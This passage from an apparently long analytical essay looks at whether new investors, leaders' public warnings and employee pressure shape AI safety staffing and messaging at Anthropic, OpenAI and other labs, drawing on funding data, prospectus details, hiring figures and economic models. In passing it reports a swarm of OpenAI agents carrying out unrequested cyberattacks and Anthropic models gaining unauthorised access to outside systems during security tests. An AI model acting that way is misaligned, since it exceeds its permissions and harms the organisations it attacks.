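| February 2026 | Series G, including state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock-market listing and a private sale to suppliers | Nearly $120 billion |

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and completed its listing on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time.

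By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for the listing. Its first two rounds, which included the effective altruists, had supplied $704 million, or 0.5% of that. Early investors paid far less per share, so their percentage of the ownership was higher than their percentage of the funding. Even so, Anthropic is a very clear example of a lab whose risk-concerned funders became financially unimportant.

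### What the new owners can vote on

Anthropic's two biggest strategic investors, Amazon and Google, hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, all in Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, takes these stakes from the final prospectus, the document that sets out the terms of a share sale. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including Google's part of the private sale.

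The seven founders control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and the ordinary shareholders split the rest. That vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, fills the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the trust has had that right since February 2026. So even if every outside shareholder wanted fewer safety researchers and voted together, the founders could outvote them and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

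Anthropic's largest new investors have no votes, like FTX and Moskovitz before them, so the change of owners is smaller than it appears from the sums invested.

The early investors did lose the director Tallinn had argued for. Muehlhauser is not among the seven directors Palazzolo lists in a May 2026 company profile for The Information. They are the two Amodeis, Razavi of Spark Capital, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and three current or former executives of other large companies. If the first investors influenced safety staffing through Muehlhauser's seat, that staffing should have suffered after he left.

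The trust might have taken over that job, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Safety at Anthropic therefore depends most on the founders, as the founders' explanation would predict, but the founders wrote these rules themselves.

Amazon and Google also have influence that doesn't come from their shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these partners might put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's.

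Zinner cautions that such contracts don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But suppliers could still affect staffing without mentioning safety, because a company with large bills will hire salespeople whatever its founders believe. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

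### Did safety staffing fall?

Nobody has published counts of Anthropic's safety staff from before and after its investors changed. Palazzolo puts the company's total headcount at roughly 300 in December 2023 and around 3,000 in May 2026, and Nolan puts it at more than 5,000 by late November.

When a company grows that fast, the number of safety staff can rise while their share of all staff falls. If a hypothetical lab grew from 100 employees to 4,000 and its safety staff grew from 20 to 200, their share would fall from 20% to 5%. Someone who thought risk-concerned funders had kept safety a priority would cite the falling share, while someone who credited the founders would cite the rising number.

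Suppose 80 of the invented lab's first 100 employees were researchers, including the safety staff, and 1,000 of its later 4,000 employees are. Safety staff would then have fallen from 25% of researchers to 20%. Most of the much larger drop in their share of all staff would have come from hiring people who do no research.

If alignment is a fixed list of hard problems, the number of safety staff matters and their share of the workforce doesn't, because 200 people will get through the list faster than 20 however many salespeople the company employs. But the falling share is bad news if every new product and customer creates more to check, or if safety staff need influence in internal arguments.

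The best before-and-after evidence comes from job advertisements. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in the year to March 2026. Within that total, jobs helping customers use AI rose from 5% to 11%. The study has no separate category for safety. If the shares of all other jobs shrank proportionally, safety's share of openings would have fallen by about a sixth, for example from 12% to 10%.

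Anthropic's share of sales roles rose 14 points that year, which included its first two rounds with Gulf state money. OpenAI's share also rose, from 18% to 28%. If we assume that any fast-growing AI company would have had the same ten-point rise, the change of investors could explain at most four of Anthropic's 14 points, and other differences between the two labs could also account for those four. OpenAI was taking money from new investors as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Still, the similar rise at both labs suggests that the main cause was the growing number of customers at each.

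Computing power is another possible measure, because safety researchers need it for experiments. Anthropic published a breakdown of its own use in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. A figure for one week can't show a trend. It also doesn't show how many people work on safety, since a researcher who trains large models can use far more computing power than one who studies a small model closely.

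Anthropic was still hiring for safety after its investors changed. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes advertisements that July for analysts who would stop its models from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. But commercial investors also have reason to want such analysts, since a company whose product helped with an attack could lose its customers and face large lawsuits. They have less obvious reason to want research on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet. A lab under commercial pressure might therefore keep its safety headcount up while shifting the mix of jobs towards protecting its product. There is too little public evidence to tell whether this has happened at Anthropic.

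Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of safety work, because automated systems now do some of it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug-bounty programme could, at least for attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic built an automated system to do this and declared the goal complete in October. If a few engineers with such a system can do work that used to take a large team, a lab could employ fewer safety staff and still test its models more thoroughly.

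Some of the people doing this work don't think it is enough. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Both judgements could be right even though Anthropic's safety team has grown a great deal since 2021, because its models have also become much more capable.

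### A looser policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also changed in 2026. Time reported in February that the company had dropped its promise not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), by August Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and had changed how it reviews and redacts its risk assessments.

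The February change came in the same month as the $30 billion round, but it is hard to blame the investors from Singapore or Abu Dhabi for it. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, defended the change, telling Time that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. Karnofsky, a former funder concerned about AI risk, had been hired to work on the policy. The new investors may have made the founders more willing to compete, but fear of falling behind OpenAI could have done that on its own.

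### Did Amodei soften his message for shareholders?

A change of investors could affect what leaders say even if it did not affect staffing. Autumn 2026 is a good period in which to check this, because Amodei published a long essay about risk before the listing and another after it, and Anthropic filed its document for investors between the two essays.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

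In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that a catastrophic incident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

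In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Ortutay counted 93 pages about risk in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills considered these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock-market listings. Mowshowitz, however, thought the same document played the danger down, partly because it treated alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. He also thought Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

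The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. The reporters compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, most of which have no reason to mention human extinction. Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. His comparison is the one we need to tell whether Anthropic changed its message for investors, and by that comparison the filing is milder. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which would matter a great deal to an investor who believed him.

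The documents serve different purposes, which can explain part of the gap. Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. This encourages a long list of dangers, with human extinction described in much the same flat tone as the loss of key staff. Protecting itself this way gives a company little reason to argue, as Amodei did in September, that everyone should slow down. So neither the number of pages nor the flat tone is good evidence of how worried the company is.

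Anthropic's statements about politics are harder to explain as an attempt to please investors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash" and regulatory action that its rivals might escape. Anthropic also said it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue. The risk was real, since the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had mocked Amodei online in September.

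Anthropic had to disclose the danger, since hiding it would have invited lawsuits, but it didn't have to say that it expected to carry on. A company that wanted above all to comfort shareholders could have promised to be quieter. Still, Anthropic's stated expectation is not a binding promise, so the company could stop next year without breaking its word.

Other Anthropic documents that autumn were more cheerful. Daniela Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that safe AI was a necessary step towards the technology's benefits, not "a competitive differentiator". Her brother had written a month earlier that Anthropic wanted to make safety something AI companies compete on. She may only have meant that every company should make its AI safe, but her emphasis differs from his, and she was writing for different readers.

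Ten days after the listing closed, Amodei (2026) told the company's new shareholders and the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI had reached its most dangerous stage and that developers needed to slow down. He also said that good choices could make the risks very small, and that a complete stop was neither possible nor desirable. But he had said similar things about the benefits of AI in September, so he does not seem to have become more hopeful to please the shareholders.

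Amodei's willingness to keep warning people suggests that investors don't determine what he says. It is weaker evidence that investors lack this influence at other companies, because few chief executives have as little to fear from shareholders. With the support of the founders' 50.1%, he can displease the other shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company without losing his job.

His message did change over these years, but the reasons he gives have nothing to do with who owned Anthropic. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By September 2026 he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the incident with OpenAI's agents.

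### Why the change of owners proves so little

Anthropic's investors changed while it was growing from a research lab into one of the largest software businesses in the world. Almost any company growing that fast would hire salespeople faster than alignment researchers, even one that Tallinn owned outright. State funds invested billions because customers were already paying for Claude, so the rising share of sales jobs and the new owners may both result from the same commercial success.

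We can't separate the effect of growth from the effect of ownership, because no lab has grown as fast as Anthropic while keeping its risk-concerned funders, or changed its funders without growing. Safe Superintelligence has stayed small, but it relied on venture firms from early on, so it never went through a similar change in funders.

Money for safety salaries is also no longer scarce. Employing 200 safety staff at $500,000 each would cost Anthropic $100 million a year. That would have used up most of the Series A in 2021, but it is less than 0.1% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the listing and private sale, according to Zinner. A funder worried about risk could have made a real difference in 2021 by paying for safety researchers. Even if safety staffing depended on such funders then, it could now survive the dilution of their stakes.

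Recruitment makes the test harder still. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but if he is even partly right, the company's reputation keeps attracting safety staff for years after the people who created it have lost influence. Part of that reputation may date from 2021, when Tallinn and Moskovitz publicly backed the company. Someone who joins the alignment team in 2026 because Anthropic is "the safety lab" could be there partly because of them, even if neither has had any say in the company since.

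## Do safety researchers choose employers by what leaders say?

Researchers who join Anthropic because it is "the safety lab" are partly choosing a reputation, and a chief executive can add to that reputation just by talking about risk. If enough researchers choose this way, a leader's words can increase safety staffing even if the leader is insincere. But a researcher comparing two labs will also look at pay, computing power, future colleagues and what each lab has done. A lab whose leader sounds worried may be better on several of these.

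### Less pay for a worried boss

In economics, a compensating difference is the extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, or the pay workers give up to get a pleasant one. Night shifts, for example, usually pay more than day shifts. Similarly, a researcher who fears AI might accept a lower salary, or a move to another city, to work under leaders who seem to share that fear.

In a simple model, a researcher with offers from labs A and B takes A's if

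w_A + v·c_A > w_B + v·c_B

Here w is the salary, c is how worried the lab's leader seems, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (very), and v is the yearly pay a researcher would give up to work for the most worried leader instead of the least worried one. Suppose lab A has a very worried leader and offers $430,000, while lab B has an unworried leader and offers $500,000. A researcher whose v is $100,000 takes A's offer, which is worth $530,000 to them, while a researcher whose v is zero takes B's. Lab A therefore hires the people who care most about risk, who are also the most likely to want safety jobs, and pays them less.

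### Biologists and Brazilian job-seekers

We could measure a compensating difference by comparing salaries in jobs with and without the attractive feature, but this can mislead if the best workers get both the feature and higher pay. For example, a brilliant biologist might have two offers of $110,000 from employers that let her publish her research and one of $125,000 from an employer that doesn't. A weaker biologist might have one offer of $70,000 with publishing and two of $80,000 without. On average, the jobs with publishing pay about $96,700 and the others $95,000, so freedom to publish seems to come with slightly higher pay. Yet the first biologist would have to give up $15,000 for it and the second $10,000.

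Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before they accepted one. In simplified form, his method fits the equation

ln w_ij = α_i + βS_ij + ε_ij

where w_ij is the salary in offer j to scientist i, and S_ij measures how much the job lets them take part in science. The term α_i covers everything about the scientist that raises all of their offers, such as talent, and ε_ij is whatever remains. That leaves β as the price of science to the same person. Stern found that it was negative, so the more scientific jobs paid less, and this was still true when he looked only at offers from outside universities. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same scientist.

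Stern's study of biologists supports the idea that researchers will accept lower pay in exchange for something else they value. But the biologists accepted it because of what they could do at work, not because of their employer's opinions. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is the freedom to do serious safety research, which a leader who worries about risk may or may not provide.

A field experiment in Brazil comes closer to testing the effect of what employers say. Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Polarizing Corporations*, worked with Catho, the largest job-matching platform in Latin America, to test whether people prefer companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. In late 2022, 1,206 job-seekers each rated 20 made-up job postings from 1 to 7. They knew the postings were invented but had reason to answer honestly, because Catho would use their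 ratings to match them with real jobs.

The researchers randomly varied the wage, the benefits, the company's finances and whether the posting contained an ESG statement or certificate. Postings with neither had a filler sentence of about the same length. Because the researchers assigned the ESG signal at random, better pay or a richer employer can't explain why people liked the jobs with it more.

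On average, the ESG signal raised interest as much as a wage increase of about 10%. It was worth about as much as a private pension plan, and 60% as much as being able to work from home. In the researchers' economic model, skilled workers valued it at about 16% of pay (0.150 log points) and unskilled workers at a little over 1% (0.014). AI researchers are highly skilled, so they might value such a signal more than the average job-seeker does.

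If safety researchers valued having a leader who worries about AI risk as much as skilled Brazilian workers value ESG in an employer, a lab with such a leader could pay $430,000 where its rival had to pay $500,000. A budget of $10 million would then employ 23 researchers instead of 20. That advantage would be useful but far too small to explain why xAI had two or three people on its safety team while OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. The effect could be bigger if labs are short of suitable candidates rather than money, because a lab that lost a candidate to a preferred rival would have nobody else to hire.

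The experiment measured interest in a job, not whether anyone took it. The job-seekers also knew only what they read in the postings about the invented companies, whereas a safety researcher with an offer from Anthropic can ask friends who work there. An employer's statement should therefore matter less to the researcher. Colonnelli and colleagues found the strongest responses to environmental practices and to certificates from outside bodies, and no statistically significant average effect for statements about social or governance practices. A chief executive's speech about extinction is more like a company's own statement than like a certificate.

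### Why people left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that safety had become a lower priority than products, and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

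OpenAI's leaders were still talking about catastrophe when Leike left. Less than a year earlier, the company had warned of human extinction when it announced his team. If stated concern were enough to keep safety researchers, he would probably have stayed. He complained that OpenAI's decisions didn't match its words.

John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that August and stayed there only about six months, gave gentler reasons. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, alongside people deeply engaged with the same topics. He also said that lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving, and that its leaders were committed to investing in it. Departing co-founders have reasons to be polite, but if his account is taken at face value, he chose Anthropic for the work and the colleagues.

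After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and doesn't train frontier models. So people who were unhappy with OpenAI didn't always move to the large lab whose chief executive sounded most worried about risk.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar departure in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after the company put its safety and research teams under one vice-president. OpenAI had now made its safety organisation report to a research leader twice in less than two years. Heidecke had joined in 2021 and had led safety systems since 2024. The timing suggests that he was reacting more to the reorganisation than to anything Altman had said about risk, although he may have had private reasons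 for leaving.

### Three people who joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full explanation of why he joined Anthropic. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks from advanced AI, and he left in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. His main reason was that he thought the work was important and well suited to his skills. He also wanted to see from the inside how a frontier lab makes decisions he had written about.

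The lab's attitude to risk did matter to him. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought its approach to safety was better and closer to his own views. But he also believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or employee there. He put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. So the lab's leaders had to be concerned enough for him to do useful work, and more concerned than leaders at the alternatives, but they didn't have to be as concerned as he was.

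Carlsmith also negotiated the freedom to write publicly about AI without the company's approval, except about his work there, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that losing the ability to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. This freedom is a condition of employment, like the freedom to publish that Stern's biologists valued, and a leader can grant it without making public statements.

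Shaya Zarkesh put more weight on the people in charge. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed that it selects altruistic employees and leaders, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. His letter came after a public wave of resignations in September, when employees asked former colleagues to consider whether they should keep working on the technology (Fortune, 2026).

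This is the clearest case of someone choosing a lab for its leader's apparent values, but Zarkesh wasn't a safety researcher. He trained models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. If leaders who worry about risk also attract people like him, a lab can gain as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, and the share of its staff working on safety may not rise.

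Such recruits could still affect safety staffing later. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. A lab whose capabilities researchers already worry about risk should find this easier, since fewer of them would resent the change or quit. A leader's reputation in 2024 could therefore increase safety staffing in 2026 through internal transfers.

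Zarkesh also describes how belief in a leader's good intentions can fade. He came to think that people who trusted Anthropic more than its rivals could justify almost any compromise that kept it ahead. The more he saw competitors share its concerns about AI, the harder he found it to believe that Anthropic had to lead the race. If he is typical, a leader's stated concern attracts staff less strongly when rival leaders sound worried too.

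Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025. When he left in 2026, he wrote a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter short on specifics but suggestive of tension inside the company. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he wanted to say goodbye before a period of quiet. He didn't leave to join a lab whose leader sounded more worried, so his departure is little evidence of how researchers choose between labs.

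### Who moves where

The most widely quoted figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks technology hiring. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost | Moves to Anthropic for each move back |
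|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | n/a |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | Almost 11 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | Not given |

The hiring ratios in the table also come from SignalFire, and OODA Loop reported them later in 2025. All the figures on moves and hiring cover engineers in general, and safety researchers are probably a small part of that group.

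Even for engineers, the pattern doesn't match what leaders say very well. Demis Hassabis has voiced concern about AI for years, yet DeepMind had the most lopsided ratio. Meta's chief executive says the least about catastrophe, yet its ratio of engineers hired to engineers lost was nearly as high as OpenAI's. SignalFire explained part of the flow to Anthropic by noting that Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and that DeepMind had a larger group of long-serving staff who were ready to move.

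Lab size can also distort the ratios if they are simple counts of moves. Suppose one lab has 3,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 1% of each group moves to the other lab every year. Thirty engineers will move to the smaller lab and ten to the larger one, a ratio of three to one, even though both groups are equally likely to switch.

DeepMind researchers seem to have kept moving to Anthropic. According to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers now join Anthropic. Its best-known example is Jeff Dean, who is famous for building Google's computing systems, not for safety research. Something at Anthropic attracts people who don't do safety work, and it probably attracts safety researchers too.

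### Shares, charity and computing power

Pay is an obvious possible reason for researchers' choice of employer, although Anthropic has not always offered the most. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was making enormous offers to AI researchers, and Amodei was unwilling to match them, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Employees who turned Meta down seem to have given up higher pay to stay, as the theory of compensating differences predicts.

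But they also owned Anthropic shares. OODA Loop put the company's value at $170 billion in 2025, and by late 2026 it was worth about $1.5 trillion, almost nine times as much. Each existing share gained less than that because Anthropic issued many new ones in between. Still, employees who stayed probably did very well, whether they stayed out of principle or because the shares looked cheap. TechRepublic says the 80% retention figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, who joined when the company was worth far less and had the most to gain by staying.

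Anthropic also pays in a form that appeals to altruists in particular. According to one employee, fairly early staff could pledge up to half of their shares to charity and the company would add three times as much. Later staff get an equal match on up to a quarter of their shares. An early employee with $4 million in shares could pledge $2 million and direct $8 million to charity. The match is worth a lot, but only to people who already want to give money away, so it would attract people from effective altruism even if Amodei never spoke about risk.

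Carlsmith seriously considered refusing his shares, because they would give him a financial reason to favour Anthropic's success over safety. He accepted them for the time being, partly to donate and partly for the freedom and security the money would bring. He also pointed out that paying safety staff much less than other researchers has a drawback, because many strong researchers care about both safety and money. A lab that paid its safety staff too little could fill the team with the most committed people and lose some of the most able.

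Anthropic's leaders evidently worry that money has become too much of an attraction. In August 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company asks job candidates bluntly about money because Amodei fears that people are joining for the wrong reasons. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reported that, after the stock-market listing made hundreds of employees millionaires, he asked new hires to tell rival companies why they had turned them down. Their answers would be interesting but not very reliable, because few people would admit, when their new boss has asked them to explain their choice, that they joined for the shares.

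Anthropic's IPO may eventually provide a better test. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, asks what employees will do now that many are rich. Once they can sell their shares, they have less financial reason to stay. If safety researchers then stay at a higher rate than equally rich engineers, something about the safety work or the company's attitude to risk is probably keeping them. If both groups leave at the same rate, shared concern about risk was probably less important than it seemed.

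Computing power matters too, as Leike's complaint about OpenAI shows. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky said some ways to reduce risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. He also predicted that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find recruiting easier because some people want to work at the frontier and win. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, which gives him a reason to think its competitiveness helps. If his prediction also holds for safety researchers, they are attracted to a lab partly by its ability to build the models they fear.

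Anthropic offers nearly all of these attractions, so it is hard to tell whether safety researchers join for them or for its leaders' stated concern about risk. xAI had plenty of money and computing power and a founder who had warned about AI for years, yet its safety team stayed tiny. This suggests that a leader's warnings don't attract many safety researchers if the lab gives those researchers little influence, although xAI may also have tried to hire very few.

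### Colleagues attract colleagues

Schulman wanted to work with people who cared about alignment, and Carlsmith saw colleagues with a similar focus as one benefit of working at Anthropic. Researchers learn from each other, check each other's experiments and need allies in arguments with management, so hiring safety researchers is easier for a lab that already has a good safety team.

A small early lead can therefore grow even if the leader says nothing more. Suppose lab A starts with 12 safety researchers and lab B with 8, and over the next few years 100 newcomers choose between them in proportion to the size of the existing teams. Sixty join A and 40 join B, so the teams grow to 72 and 48 people, and the gap between them widens from 4 to 24. If newcomers prefer large teams more strongly, and 75 of them choose A, the teams end up with 87 and 33 people.

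In the example, what the leaders said during those years made no difference. The first few researchers at A might have joined because of a speech, or because they were friends of the founders, as many were at Anthropic. Someone who saw only the final numbers could easily credit A's leader with the whole gap of 54.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, has recommended that talented engineers consider working at Anthropic. Newcomers who follow that advice are relying on the adviser's view of the company, which may partly reflect what Amodei says but can also reflect Anthropic's published research or reports from its employees.

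### Moving people is not adding them

Even if leaders' words attract safety researchers, a comparison of labs will exaggerate how much those words add to the field. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers, split equally between two labs. One lab's leader starts to talk about catastrophe, and 20 researchers move there from the other lab. The first lab now has 40 more safety researchers than the second, 70 to 30, but the field still has 100.

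Each person who moves counts twice, once as a gain for one lab and once as a loss for the other. If m people move and n people enter the field to join the first lab, the gap between two labs that began as equals is

gap = 2m + n

while the field has gained only n. If the speeches had also persuaded five people to leave other careers, the labs would have 75 and 30. Someone comparing them would credit the leader with 45 safety researchers, nine times the number the field had gained.

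This assumes that the lab that loses people doesn't replace them. If it hires 20 replacements from outside the field, the labs have 70 and 50 people, so the field grows to 120 and the gap between the labs shrinks from 40 to 20. OpenAI did something like this when it rebuilt its alignment team after the Anthropic group left in 2020–21. Competition for researchers may therefore grow the field most when it leaves the smallest difference in staffing between labs.

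In an online discussion, people in the AI safety community disagreed about what share of safety staff Anthropic already employs. One commenter estimated that it employs about 55% of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent. Another doubted this, especially if the count included people without technical jobs. The first replied that the estimate came from spreadsheets kept over several years and discussed with others. A simple count by employer gave a figure well above half, but the commenter thought this was an overcount.

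The weighting makes the estimate hard to check, because it depends on one person's opinion of everyone's ability. The estimate also leaves out safety staff with no connection to effective altruism, who may be a large part of the teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But even if the true figure is only a third, Anthropic can't keep growing its safety team for long by hiring from the same community. It will increasingly have to train newcomers or move its own capabilities researchers into safety work, as Zarkesh says it has begun to do.

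Carlsmith saw the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic as a serious argument against joining. They may start to think alike, hesitate to criticise their employer, and all suffer if something goes wrong there. Some would also be more useful at a non-profit, in government or at a lab with fewer people like them. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place to do his particular job.

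## Can employees change what leaders say about risk?

When a lab hires many researchers who worry about risk, they can argue with its chief executive, embarrass the company or quit. The best available test of whether they make leaders sound more worried comes from July to October 2026, when more than a thousand AI employees signed a public letter about the pace of progress, two Anthropic researchers resigned and explained why, four lab leaders endorsed a slowdown, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

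### How staff could affect what a leader says

Colleagues may persuade the leader. Safety researchers often know about a model's bad behaviour before the chief executive does, and they can show the leader their results. A leader who has been persuaded is likely to sound as worried in private as in public, and to stay worried after those colleagues have left. Persuasion can fail, as it did at OpenAI with Page Hedley's plan for a coalition of labs.

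A leader whom nobody has persuaded might still give in to the threat of resignations or protest. Suppose n employees would quit if the leader stayed silent, each would cost r to replace, and speaking out would cost the lab c in lost sales and political goodwill. A leader who cared only about money would speak out if

n × r > c

If 20 researchers would quit over their leaders' silence about risk, and each would cost $3 million to replace, staying silent would cost the lab $60 million. Avoiding that loss would justify publishing a statement that costs $10 million in goodwill, but not giving up a $1 billion contract. Threats to quit should therefore produce worried statements more easily than expensive decisions.

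AI employees have leverage over their leaders. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board gave way within days. But they were not using that leverage to make him more cautious.

Leaders may also say things to attract new employees, without any current employee asking them to. In his January 2016 email to his OpenAI co-founders, Ilya Sutskever told them to expect less openness later, but wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". He chose a public position partly for the people it would attract, and expected to drop it later. A leader could use warnings about catastrophe in the same way, but the email is about openness and isn't evidence that anyone did.

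### What earlier protests achieved

Google's employees had the clearest success. In 2018, several thousand of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen reportedly resigned. Managers had defended the work as non-offensive, but on 1 June they told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published AI Principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

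Here the leaders defended one position, then took another after the staff protested. The change is hard to explain without the protest. However, the contract was small for a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost little. The change also didn't last. In February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 achieved less. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after internal channels had failed. They did not ask leaders to give warnings themselves. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. It had also released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May, before the letter, after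 journalists revealed that people who refused to sign could lose their shares. California later included some whistleblower protections in SB 53.

In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They asked their own companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google and the rest from OpenAI. People outside the AI companies organised the letter.

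Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Google's employees had supplied about seven times as many signatures as OpenAI's, so if the number of signatures had determined which leader responded, we would have expected Google's to respond first. A few dozen people may have more influence at a smaller company, or Altman may already have agreed with Amodei. Within days OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, on terms that it said kept the red lines. Employees had asked for solidarity with Anthropic, and OpenAI adopted the same red lines but did not refuse to make a deal.

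The Maven and military-use letters also concerned how customers use AI, so a leader could accept every demand in them without saying anything about catastrophe.

### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other companies suggest that employees can affect public positions, but sorting and common causes could again explain the results. *Why do corporations engage in LGBT rights activism?* (Maks-Solomon and Drewry, 2021) found that large American companies with organised groups of LGBT employees were more likely to support LGBT rights in public. The most obvious explanation is that the groups lobbied their leaders.

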